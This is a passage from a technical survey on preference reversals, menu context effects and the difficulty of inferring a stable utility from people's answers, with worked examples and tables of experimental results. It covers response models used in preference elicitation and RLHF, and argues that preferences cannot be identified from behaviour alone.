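Preferences may not split evenly, however, and people may make more mistakes in one task than in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, allowed for both possibilities. Let p be the share of true preferences that favour the safer bet. Let a be the share of cases in which people both choose the safer bet and price it higher, and d the share in which they do both for the long shot. Let b be the share in which they choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite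 reversal. If all the inconsistency came from independent errors, then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The left-hand side cannot exceed 0.25. In their first experiment, with 173 students, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. Two further experiments gave 0.315 and 0.27, so no value of p fits any of the three results.

Random error is a slightly more plausible explanation for the casino results. It would roughly reproduce the results for the favourable bets if 86% of true preferences were for the long shot, prices always reflected true preferences, and 46% of choices were wrong, which is little better than tossing a coin. But the students in the first experiment did not seem to be choosing at random. 65% of them never described a preference as slight, and their preferences were as strong when they reversed as when they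 didn't.

Repeated choices provide a better test. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked people to choose many times between bets and sums of cash, and inferred from these choices how much each bet was worth to them. Most reversals disappeared, and the rest were small. When the same people stated the values directly, the usual pattern of reversals was strong again. People were fairly consistent within each task, but their answers differed between tasks.

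### Opposite conclusions from the same user

Suppose a user always chooses the safer bet but always puts a higher price on the long shot. Two systems use the static model to find out which bet has the higher utility. Both start from even odds and assume that each answer has an independent 3% chance of being wrong. The first system asks the user to choose between the bets, while the second asks for a price for each and takes a higher price to mean a higher utility.

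After one choice, the first system assigns a probability of 97% to the safer bet having the higher utility. The second assigns 97% to the long shot after one pair of prices. After three rounds of the same questions, both probabilities have risen to 99.997%. Neither system has received a contradictory answer, so neither has evidence in its own data that its response model is wrong. If they had to act for the user, they would pick different bets.

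A third system that asks both kinds of question would at least receive conflicting evidence. After three choices and three pairs of prices, its probability is back at 50%. Its model can explain the answers only if three of the six were slips, which at an error rate of 3% would happen about once in 2,000 sets of six. A designer who checked would see that the model fits badly. The problem is easier to miss with a logistic response model, because the system would infer that the user is indifferent between the bets, when the user may have a firm view each time.

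The same problem can arise with standard gambles. An interviewer can state the odds of a lottery and ask the patient to choose between it and a certain outcome, or ask the patient to name the odds that would make the two equally good. Procedure invariance means that it makes no difference which question the interviewer asks. If it fails, a response model estimated from answers to one question may be wrong for the other.

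### Cyclic preferences or inconsistent methods

A preference reversal has two possible explanations. One is that prices and choices both reflect preferences accurately, but the preferences form a cycle. Someone might prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safer bet. They would then price the long shot above $5 and the safer bet below $5, producing a reversal without making any mistake. Some economists have developed theories that permit such cycles, but no utility function can represent a cycle. The other explanation is that procedure invariance fails. In that case, choices alone might still follow a utility function, but prices would not reveal the same one.

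Slovic describes a 1990 experiment in which he, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations. They looked at people who chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, and whose two prices fell on either side of a cash amount set in advance. For example, someone might price the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6 when the cash amount was $5. The researchers also had these people choose between each bet and the cash.

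| Safer bet or $5? | Long shot or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Long shot | Preferences form a cycle |
| $5 | $5 | Price of the long shot is too high |
| Safer bet | Long shot | Price of the safer bet is too low |
| Safer bet | $5 | Both prices are off |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were preference reversals, which is the usual rate. Only 10% of these reversals involved a cycle of preferences. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, meaning that the preference changed with the way of asking. Setting too high a price on the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals.

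Loomes and Pogrebna object that participants' payments depended only on which bet they priced higher. Participants therefore had no incentive to get the amounts right, which makes it hard to establish that a price was too high. They also object that using a single cash amount could miss cycles that would have appeared at another amount. Their own experiments, which did reward accurate prices, still support the main conclusion: most people's choices were consistent with a single ranking, allowing for some randomness. But people overpriced both kinds of bet compared with their choices, not only the long shot.

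"Overpriced" here means only that the price is higher than the person's choices imply. As Slovic points out, it doesn't follow that the choices show what the person really prefers.

### Why prices and choices differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the high prices by anchoring and adjustment. People start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but they don't lower it enough. The safer bet in the casino needs only a small adjustment, from 12 chips to the average result of 9, but for the long shot the player has to come down from 79. A player who stops at 20 has priced the long shot well above the safer bet.

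Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prizes barely affected choices (−0.03). Possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices. One participant in a third experiment said that looking at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

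Even an irrelevant number can serve as an anchor. Weber and Johnson describe an experiment in which researchers turned the last four digits of each student's Social Security number into a price, then asked whether the student would want more or less than that for a gamble. The digits influenced the prices the students then set, though the students denied it.

Scale compatibility, a more general explanation, holds that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people who set one focus more on the dollars they could win than on the probabilities. If this is right, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. Slovic reports that replacing cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two reduced the reversal rate from 41% to 24%. The remaining 24% needs some other explanation.

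Compatibility also predicts reversals when no risk is involved. In another experiment that Slovic reports, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher immediate cash value on the later payment.

Both explanations place the distortion mainly in the prices, but choices may also be biased, so a system that asks only for choices may not avoid the problem. According to the prominence hypothesis, people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they adjust options until they are equally good. Choosing the option that is better on the most important feature is easy to do and to justify, whereas making two options equal requires people to work out how much of one thing they would give up for another.

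In one study, people chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose directly, 67% favoured the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in so that the programmes would be equally attractive. If the missing figure was the cost of the more expensive programme, which was $55 million in the direct choice, anyone who wrote a lower number was implying that $55 million was too much. From answers like these, the researchers inferred that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The two methods would lead a government to fund different programmes, and it is not obvious which method gives too much weight to lives or to money.

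Imprecise valuation may also contribute. In the casino, a sensible price for the safer bet could be no higher than 12 chips, but one for the long shot could be as high as 79. People who are unsure what the bets are worth can therefore overprice the long shot by more. Loomes and Pogrebna trace this idea to MacCrimmon and Smith (1986), who expected the asymmetry to reverse if people stated values as probabilities instead of cash. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, replicated the standard pattern and found that people took longer over choices that led to reversals. They explain this by noisy valuations, which alone would make some choices slow, combined with a tendency to overprice the long shot.

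### Practice, penalties and markets

People with these inconsistent preferences can lose money without playing a bet. Suppose someone prices the long shot at 20 points and the safer bet at 9, but would choose the safer bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 20, swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and buy that back for 9. The person again owns neither bet but has lost 11 points. This is called a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven participants from their third experiment who had shown this inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump, but two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

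Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made people go through the losing trades whenever their choices and prices conflicted. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that these participants quickly learned to be consistent and applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. In later studies of this kind, people became consistent mostly by lowering their prices for long shots. But a person can escape such a money pump by changing either the choice or the price, so the resulting consistency doesn't reveal which answer was right to begin with.

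Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tested preference reversals in repeated auctions. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, even with immediate feedback and financial incentives. By the fifth round, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals were no more common in one direction than in the other. Five rounds of individual pricing without an auction did not produce the same result, which suggests that the auction had an effect beyond that of practice.

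The auction may have taught people to correct their mistakes, or they may have copied the market price. In Cox and Grether's selling auctions, the market price was the second-lowest price that anyone asked, which in a group of more than three is below what the typical seller asks. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden argue that sellers who are unsure what a bet is worth will move towards that low price. Since prices for long shots have further to fall, reversals would become rarer even if nobody had discovered what the bets were worth to them. In Cox and Grether's data, the prices people asked were related to earlier market prices. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden ran repeated markets that controlled for this influence, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become rarer.

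An assistant that asks a few questions about an unfamiliar decision gives users much less practice than these markets do, and it doesn't fine them for inconsistent answers. The way it presents a gamble can still affect how consistent their answers are. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, found fewer reversals when they described bets as something to play many times instead of once.

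Memory can also make answers agree. *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory on Preference Reversals* (Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński, 2023) again found the classic reversals, but also found that correctly remembering an earlier choice could reduce them. If a user sets prices to match a choice they remember making, the prices are not independent evidence that the choice was right.

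## Explaining context-dependent answers with a stable utility

A user can have a stable utility function even if their answers depend on how a system asks. In the static model, an answer may depend on the question as well as on u, and the question includes everything the user sees, such as the other options on the menu. A designer can therefore keep u fixed and change the response model to account for the whole menu. If the new response model is correct, a system can infer a single utility function from choices that seem to contradict each other.

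The best-developed version of this defence concerns people whose choice between two options changes when a third becomes available. Some psychologists took these changes as proof that people do not maximise any fixed utility, but others have shown that someone with a fixed utility and imperfect perception would behave in much the same way.

### Three effects of adding an option

Suppose gamble A offers an 83% chance of $12 and gamble B a 67% chance of $15. Both are worth about $10 on average, and suppose that people choose each half the time. A third gamble can then change the balance between A and B:

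| Third gamble | How it compares | Typical result | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% chance of $10 | Worse than A in both respects, but safer than B | A gains on B | Attraction effect |
| 50% chance of $20 | Riskier than B, with a bigger prize | B, now the middle option, gains on A | Compromise effect |
| 82% chance of $12.20 | Almost the same as A | A loses more choices than B | Similarity effect |

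Psychologists call the third gamble a decoy. A, B and the attraction decoy come from a 1991 experiment by Douglas Wedell, which *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail. Wedell also offered A and B with a different decoy, a 62% chance of $13, which has both a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than B. With pairs like A and B, people switched gambles when the decoy changed in about 20% of cases, each time choosing the one that was better than the decoy.

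The attraction effect occurs with consumer goods too. In a 1982 experiment, 93 people chose between pairs of cars, restaurants, beers and other products. Two weeks later they saw the same pairs with a decoy added, and the share choosing the product that was better than the decoy rose by nine percentage points. *Deviations of rational choice* illustrates the compromise effect with cameras. People split about evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When a better, more expensive camera was added, about half chose the mid-priced one and a quarter chose each of the others. The exact size of such effects deserves some caution, because *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) found pitfalls in a common way of measuring them.

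The logistic, or Bradley-Terry, model cannot produce any of these effects. For a menu of any size, it gives the probability of choosing A as

Pr(A) = e^(βu(A)) / Σⱼ e^(βu(j))

where the sum covers every option on the menu. Dividing by the same expression for B cancels the sum:

Pr(A) / Pr(B) = e^(β(u(A) − u(B)))

The third option does not appear in this ratio, so it cannot change how often A is chosen relative to B. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a quarter of people choose the expensive camera, the model predicts that the other two will get 37.5% each, but the actual figures were about 25% and 50%. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, point out a similar problem with all models in which each option has a single value and a higher value always means a higher chance of being chosen. In these models, a new option cannot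 reverse which of the existing ones is chosen more often.

The random preference model, in which a person draws a utility function at random for each choice, is more flexible. It explains the similarity effect, because a person who draws a utility function that favours safe gambles will sometimes choose A and sometimes its near-copy. It could also reproduce the camera result, but only if everyone who liked the expensive camera best preferred the cheapest one to the mid-priced one, which is hard to believe. It cannot explain why an option's share rose when the menu grew in the 1982 experiment. Any utility function that ranks A first out of three options also ranks A above B when only those two are available, so adding an option cannot raise A's share.

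A system using the logistic model would draw the wrong conclusion from these choices. If a user chose A 60% of the time and B 38% of the time when the decoy was worse than A, the system would infer that A had the higher utility. With the other decoy, it might infer the opposite about the same user.

### How noisy perception could produce the effects

Howes and colleagues model a person who wants the gamble with the highest expected value but cannot calculate it exactly. The person goes through four steps:

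1. They estimate the value of each gamble from its probability and prize. These estimates contain random error, which Howes and colleagues call calculation noise.
2. They compare the gambles on one attribute at a time, noting which has the higher probability and which the bigger prize, or that the two are about equal. They occasionally get a comparison wrong.
3. They work out the expected value of each gamble in the light of the estimates, the comparisons and what gambles are usually like.
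4. They choose the gamble with the highest result.

Comparisons with a decoy can be informative even though nobody wants to choose it. In the simplest case, a person knows nothing about options A, B and the decoy D except that B is better than D. Of the six orders that were equally likely at first, three remain: B-A-D, B-D-A and A-B-D, with the best option first. B beats A in two of the three, so the person should now choose B over A. Knowing that B is better than D is evidence that B is good, and the person has no such evidence about A.

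A similar calculation works for gambles. Suppose probabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, prizes are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $24, and the two are unrelated. The highest, middle and lowest of three such probabilities are on average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the corresponding prizes are $18, $12 and $6. When the decoy is worse than A in both respects but safer than B, A has the highest probability and the middle prize, so on average it is worth 0.75 × $12 = $9. B has the lowest probability and the highest prize, and is worth 0.25 × $18 = $4.50. The same method gives the other values:

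| What the comparisons reveal | A | B | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy: A is safer, B has the bigger prize | $5.33 | $5.33 | – |
| Decoy is worse than A in both respects | $9.00 | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| Decoy is worse than B in both respects | $4.50 | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| Decoy makes B the middle option | $4.50 | $6.00 | $4.50 |

The attraction and compromise effects already appear in these numbers. A person who also has a rough estimate of each gamble's value will combine it with the comparisons, so the effects weaken as the estimates become more precise. Without calculation noise, the comparisons add nothing and the model predicts no attraction effect. The similarity effect arises differently, because people who would have chosen A divide their choices between A and the near-copy.

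In the laboratory, the comparisons are misleading because Wedell made A and B almost equally valuable, so the decoy carried no real information about which was better. Howes and colleagues' person is rational in the sense that their policy does well across the gambles they expect to meet. In the simulations, using both estimates and comparisons earned more than using estimates alone. But the policy depends on the environment. If bigger prizes always came with proportionately lower chances, a decoy would reveal little about value. The simulated attraction effect disappears or reverses as the relationship becomes that strict.

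After Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters, the model matched Wedell's main choice rates to within about 1.2 percentage points on average. It also predicted no effect for a control decoy that had a smaller prize than both of the other gambles, and people showed none. When Howes and colleagues fitted the parameters only to switches in the unexpected direction, the model still predicted the attraction effect but overestimated its size.

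It also explains why decoys have less influence when people have only a few seconds to look at the options, provided that time pressure makes the comparisons less accurate. It fits the results of *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016), which varied how much better one option was than the other. The attraction effect survived when the choice made a difference to the person's expected winnings, but vanished when the difference was large and even a noisy estimate would reveal it.

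Results with phantom decoys, which people can see but cannot choose, are less favourable to the model. If the phantom beats A, the model predicts that fewer people will choose A. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 2012) found this with gambles. But in an experiment with consumer products, 79 of 262 people reliably moved towards the option that the phantom beat, and 27 moved away from it. Another study found that the direction of the effect depended on whether people knew in advance that the phantom was unavailable. The model has no simple way to represent that difference.

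### Using the model to infer utilities

Inferring a utility from choices is harder than predicting choices from a known utility. An elicitation program cannot observe the person's noisy estimates and comparisons, so it has to consider every combination that could have led to each choice. Howes and colleagues needed between one billion and fifty billion simulated samples to build their tables of expected values, and the program would have to repeat such calculations for many candidate utility functions.

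De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, trained two neural networks to approximate the calculations. One network learns the expected utilities that a person would compute from given estimates and comparisons. The other learns how often someone with a given utility function and given noise levels would choose each option. This second network is a fast response model, which they call CRCS. A system can use it in Bayes' rule to infer a person's utility function and noise levels together.

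A simpler alternative learns context effects from data without a theory of where they come from. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, proposed the Linear Context Logit, or LCL. It is a logistic model in which the importance of each feature depends on the average features of the menu:

weights on this menu = θ + M · x̄

Here θ is a list of base weights, x̄ contains the average of each feature across the menu, and the matrix M sets how much each average raises or lowers each weight. A system estimates θ and M from choices.

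Tomlinson and Benson illustrate this with restaurants that differ in price, speed and wine. Burger Express scores −1, 2 and −1 on these features, Steak Deluxe scores 1, 0 and 1, and the diner's base weights are −1, 1 and 1. With only these two on the menu, the average price is zero, so the weights stay at their base values. Burger Express then has a utility of 2 and Steak Deluxe has 0. Adding a third restaurant with a price of 1 raises the average price to ⅓. In their example, a higher average price makes speed matter less and wine matter more, so the weights become −1, ⅔ and 1⅓. Burger Express's utility falls to 1 and Steak Deluxe's rises to ⅓. With a sharpness of 1, the odds in favour of Burger Express over Steak Deluxe fall from 7.4 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, even if nobody goes to the new restaurant.

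De Peuter and colleagues compared these models on four sets of human choices. In the first, people chose between three hotels with different prices and ratings. In the second, they judged which of two voting districts was more compact. In the third, they chose between six hypothetical cars with 21 features each, and in the fourth, they tried to find the best-value rental property out of three. The models learned from some of the choices and predicted the rest. The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, converted from the published scores.

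| Choices | Random guess | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | CRCS with LCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 33.3% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Voting districts | 50% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Cars | 16.7% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Rental properties | 33.3% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.6% |

CRCS beat Bradley-Terry on all four, but LCL did better than CRCS on the districts and the cars. De Peuter and colleagues suspected that CRCS was missing how one feature affects the importance of another, so they built a version that adjusts the weights as LCL does. This combination beat LCL on everything except the cars, where there may have been too few menus to train the neural networks properly. The improvements over Bradley-Terry are all small, at most 2.5 percentage points, so most of what makes these choices hard to predict evidently has some other source.

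The advantage was larger when data were scarce, as they usually are in preference elicitation. In simulated interviews using the recorded answers of 75 people from the property study, a program chose up to 25 questions for each person and then predicted that person's remaining answers. Both versions of CRCS predicted better than the other models at every stage after the first question. CRCS has a built-in theory of how context affects choices, while LCL has to learn the effects from each person's answers.

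Later response models have added more detail. *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a neural network that gives each option a context-free utility, then adds the effect of each other option on the menu, of each pair of other options, and so on. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also uses how long people take to choose, since they tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. But simple models remain standard. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the basis of modern reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) teaches people to answer as the model assumes, instead of changing the model, and reports that this brought their answers closer to it.

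### Situations that affect how well people can answer

Context includes experience as well as the menu, since people may find it hard to judge an option they have never tried. Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, tested this with a PowerPoint toolbar that suggested text formatting. Thirteen people answered standard gambles about different versions of the toolbar by imagining them. Another eight completed 20 formatting tasks for each question, using both alternatives, before they answered. The average utilities of the two groups differed significantly, and those who had used the toolbar mostly valued its help more. Hui and Boutilier believe that experience brought people closer to their true preferences, but acknowledge that the experiment could not establish this. The tasks also lengthened the average interview from half an hour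 to two hours.

In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, Perrault and Boutilier (2019) made experience part of the response model. Their system controls a home's heating and cooling, and might ask how much money the user would need to save on electricity to accept a one-degree change for an hour. The user can answer more easily and accurately if the home is at a similar temperature now, or was recently. The spread of errors in the answer is

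σ = c₁ + c₂ · [ |x₀ − x₁| + minᵢ (1 + h)^(t−i) · (|x₀ − xᵢ| + |x₁ − xᵢ|) ]

Here x₀ and x₁ are the conditions the user must compare, xᵢ is the condition at an earlier or present time i, and t is the present. The system looks for the experience closest to both conditions, but treats each experience as more distant the longer ago it was, at a rate of h per hour. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the minimum error and the effect of distance. The cost of asking follows the same formula, plus an extra term for conditions that are almost too similar to tell apart.

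Suppose a user has to compare 20°C with 22°C, each degree counts as one unit, both constants are 0.05 and h is 1%. If the home is at 21°C now, σ is 0.25. If it is at 10°C and has never been warmer, σ is 1.25. If it is at 10°C but was at 21°C a hundred hours ago, σ is about 0.42. So it can be worth waiting to ask, or changing the temperature partly to ask a better question.

A user's answers can depend on context even if their preferences don't change. Perrault and Boutilier prove in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous HVAC Systems* that the elicitation problem is still a POMDP. Questions do not alter the hidden, fixed reward function, but the state must also include any of the user's history that affects the answers. Their model also lets the ideal indoor temperature depend on the weather outside, so a user who wants different temperatures in summer and winter can have one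 stable utility function over combinations of indoor and outdoor conditions.

Perrault and Boutilier tested the system on simulated users with real weather data from Texas. Over 1,000 hours, a version that asked only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost earned an average of $892 after the cost of about 180 questions. A version that asked a question every hour earned $664, and a perfectly informed system would have earned $1,248. The selective version started asking more questions when winter turned to summer, but not when winter returned. These results show that the method works if people's errors follow the formula, but the experiments did not test whether they do.

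Effort matters in a different way when an assistant proposes a change and the user accepts or rejects it. A programmer may reject a large rewrite of some code because it is worse than the original, or because checking it would take all afternoon. In Zhu, Katt and Kaski's *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the probability of acceptance is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ[ΔV − ρg(d)]))

ΔV is how much better the proposal is for the user than the current version, and d is how far it departs from that version. The function g converts this distance into the burden of evaluating the proposal, ρ is how much that burden matters to the user, and κ is the sharpness of the response. If we treated every rejection as evidence of low value, we would leave out the second term and underestimate how much the user would like the larger changes.

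In Zhu and colleagues' example, the value gained equals the distance, g(d) is d², κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5:

| Distance | Value gained | Burden | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The last column gives the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the user's response is to ρ. It equals κ²g(d)² multiplied by the probabilities of acceptance and rejection. Responses to small changes provide little information about ρ because these changes take hardly any effort to evaluate, and users will reject very large changes almost regardless of ρ. Acceptance and rejection are equally likely at a distance of 2, but the information is greatest near a distance of 3, where the chance of acceptance is only about 18%. An assistant that always makes the proposal most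 likely to be accepted will therefore learn slowly how much its user can evaluate.

Zhu and colleagues tested an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each response. In one task with a high evaluation burden, it reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best assistant that planned one step ahead. When the burden was lower, it had no advantage. All the tests used simulated users who responded according to the formula above, and it remains open whether real programmers or writers do the same. In practice, it may be difficult to tell a user who finds large changes hard to check from one who simply dislikes them.

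### What better predictions show about utility

Howes and colleagues show that a person with a stable utility could display all three menu effects, so these effects alone cannot prove that people lack one. Howes and colleagues also treat the effects as evidence that people maximise value within the limits of their perception. But they acknowledge that many rules for combining estimates with comparisons would produce the same effects without maximising anything.

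Explanations that don't rely on these noisy comparisons can account for some of the same effects. Soltani and colleagues attribute decoy effects to neurons that adjust their responses to the range of values on offer. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) derives the attraction effect from limited attention and the ranking of options on each attribute. Its rule cannot produce the compromise effect, because it scores options with linear weights and no single set of weights favours the middle option over both extremes. So finding several effects in the same people can rule out some explanations, but it leaves others.

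One proposed test is to repeat the choice after removing the decoy. *Learning What to Want* argues that value is "contextual and labile", rather than a stable preference that people gradually discover through extra options. If people learned their preference from the decoy, they should keep it when the decoy is removed, but if the menu creates the value, they should return to their earlier choice and the effect should be repeatable. The paper cites evidence that the effect is repeatable. However, Howes and colleagues' model predicts the same result if people make fresh estimates and comparisons each time. A repeatable effect therefore counts against a preference that people discover once and remember, but not against a stable utility that they perceive imperfectly at every choice.

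Better predictions are also weak evidence because a flexible model can fit choices without identifying a genuine utility. In *DeepHalo*, every option has a context-free utility because the designers built one into the equation. LCL has a similar problem. If Tomlinson and Benson measured price relative to the expensive restaurants instead of the average, the base weights in their example would change from −1, 1 and 1 to −1, 0 and 2, but every prediction would stay the same. The diner's choices therefore cannot show which set of weights is the "real" one, free of the menu's influence.

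Comparing the inferred utility with other evidence about what people want is more informative. De Peuter and colleagues did this for the voting districts, where small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts by compactness. They measured agreement on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. When they fitted the models as they had for the predictions, LCL's utilities scored −0.36 and CRCS's −0.17, while Bradley-Terry's scored 0.16. Both context-dependent models had predicted people's choices better than Bradley-Terry, yet their utilities tended to put the districts in the wrong order.

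De Peuter and colleagues think this happened because they had fitted one utility function to many people with different ideas of compactness, and the models fitted some of the disagreement as context effects. They then restricted the models so that such differences would count mainly as noise. Agreement rose to 0.62 for CRCS and 0.29 for LCL. This is good evidence that a better response model can recover more meaningful utilities, although they chose the restrictions using one of the six sets of rankings and included that set in the final score. The result also depended on assumptions that did not come from the choices.

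The defence may not extend to people who choose one bet but put a higher price on another. If they do this because they price each bet on its own, making the bets easier to compare should reduce these reversals. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* found that it did not.

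## What answers alone can identify

A system that doesn't know how answers depend on utility can treat the response model as part of the hidden state and infer it together with the utility function. The belief state then assigns a probability to each pair (u, m) of a utility function u and a response model m, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as before. This works if different pairs predict different answers, but many predict exactly the same ones.

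### Explanations that fit equally well

Suppose that (u₁, m₁) and (u₂, m₂) give every answer to every question the same probability. After the user gives answer r to question q, the odds between the two pairs are

Pr(u₁, m₁ | r) / Pr(u₂, m₂ | r) = [Pr(r | q, u₁, m₁) / Pr(r | q, u₂, m₂)] × [P(u₁, m₁) / P(u₂, m₂)]

= 1 × [P(u₁, m₁) / P(u₂, m₂)]

The answers never change the odds between the two pairs. If the system starts by treating the first pair as nine times as probable as the second, it will still do so after a million answers. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. The correct pair is not identifiable from answers alone.

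Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the extreme example of someone who has a clear utility function but behaves as if they were minimising it, perhaps because of a mental problem or a misguided rule of thumb. The person's choices are consistent, so a system that assumed they were maximising would infer the opposite of what they want.

Standard gambles cannot distinguish a patient who maximises expected utility from one who minimises it. Suppose one patient gives the "best" outcome a utility of 1, the "worst" 0 and a health condition 0.7. This patient maximises, and so chooses the condition over a lottery whenever the lottery's probability l of the "best" outcome is below 0.7. A second patient has the opposite utilities (0 for the "best" outcome, 1 for the "worst" and 0.3 for the condition) and always picks the option with the lower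 expected utility. The lottery is worth 1 − l to this patient, who chooses the condition whenever 0.3 is less than 1 − l. That is also whenever l is below 0.7, so the two patients give the same answer to every gamble.

Some misleading choices are easier to detect than a minimiser's, which no rearrangement of the options would reveal. Rubinstein and Salant also describe someone who receives two job candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the top one without reading either. An observer might conclude that this person prefers that candidate, but reversing the pile would reveal the mistake.

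Some people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The safer bet may have the higher utility for them and their prices may be biased, or the long shot may have the higher utility and their choices may be biased. Both explanations can predict the same choices and prices, so we cannot tell which is right by asking more questions of these two kinds.

Ordinary comparisons have a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing A over B as

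ln(p / (1 − p)) = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value the person would see after careful thought, and β is how much attention they give it. The default η covers any other tendency to pick A, such as a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. If people choose A 60% of the time, the left-hand side is about 0.4. As with sharpness in the logistic model, a large difference that gets little attention can produce the same rate as a small one that gets a lot. The rate also fits a difference of −1 with full attention (β = 1) and a default of 1.4, in which case B is better. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any set of utilities can fit any set of choice rates. More comparisons would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which combination of difference, attention and default produced it.

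### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, does not work for preferences. In their terms, a person's policy is what the person would do in every situation, and a planner is the rule that turns preferences into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, so it serves as the response model. They assume that the system knows the whole policy, including the person's answers to questions, to show that the problem is not a shortage of data.

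Their argument starts from the fact that any preferences are compatible with any policy, because a planner could ignore preferences and always produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any preferences. An earlier result implies that, whatever the system then does, under some preferences its loss would be at least half the worst possible.

A planner that ignores preferences is absurd, and we might hope that a taste for simplicity would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour also contains it, because running the planner on the preferences gives the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Three absurd explanations come close to this limit, because each adds very little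 code to that description:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

They then argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, because it would have to specify the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The behaviour does not supply all of this information, because judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. They add that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes.

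Finally, even if someone found the sensible explanation, reversing both the preferences and how the planner acts on them would give the same behaviour and add only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which it cannot learn from observation alone.

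The weakest step is the claim that a sensible explanation must be longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose, the sensible explanation could be the shortest of all. They set such languages aside as unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. But the point about opposite preferences does not depend on the conjecture, because even a very simple account of what someone wants is about as long as the account with the opposite preferences. Small differences in length can matter, since a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes an explanation ten bits longer about a thousand times less probable. However, there is no reason to expect the true explanation to be the shorter of the two.

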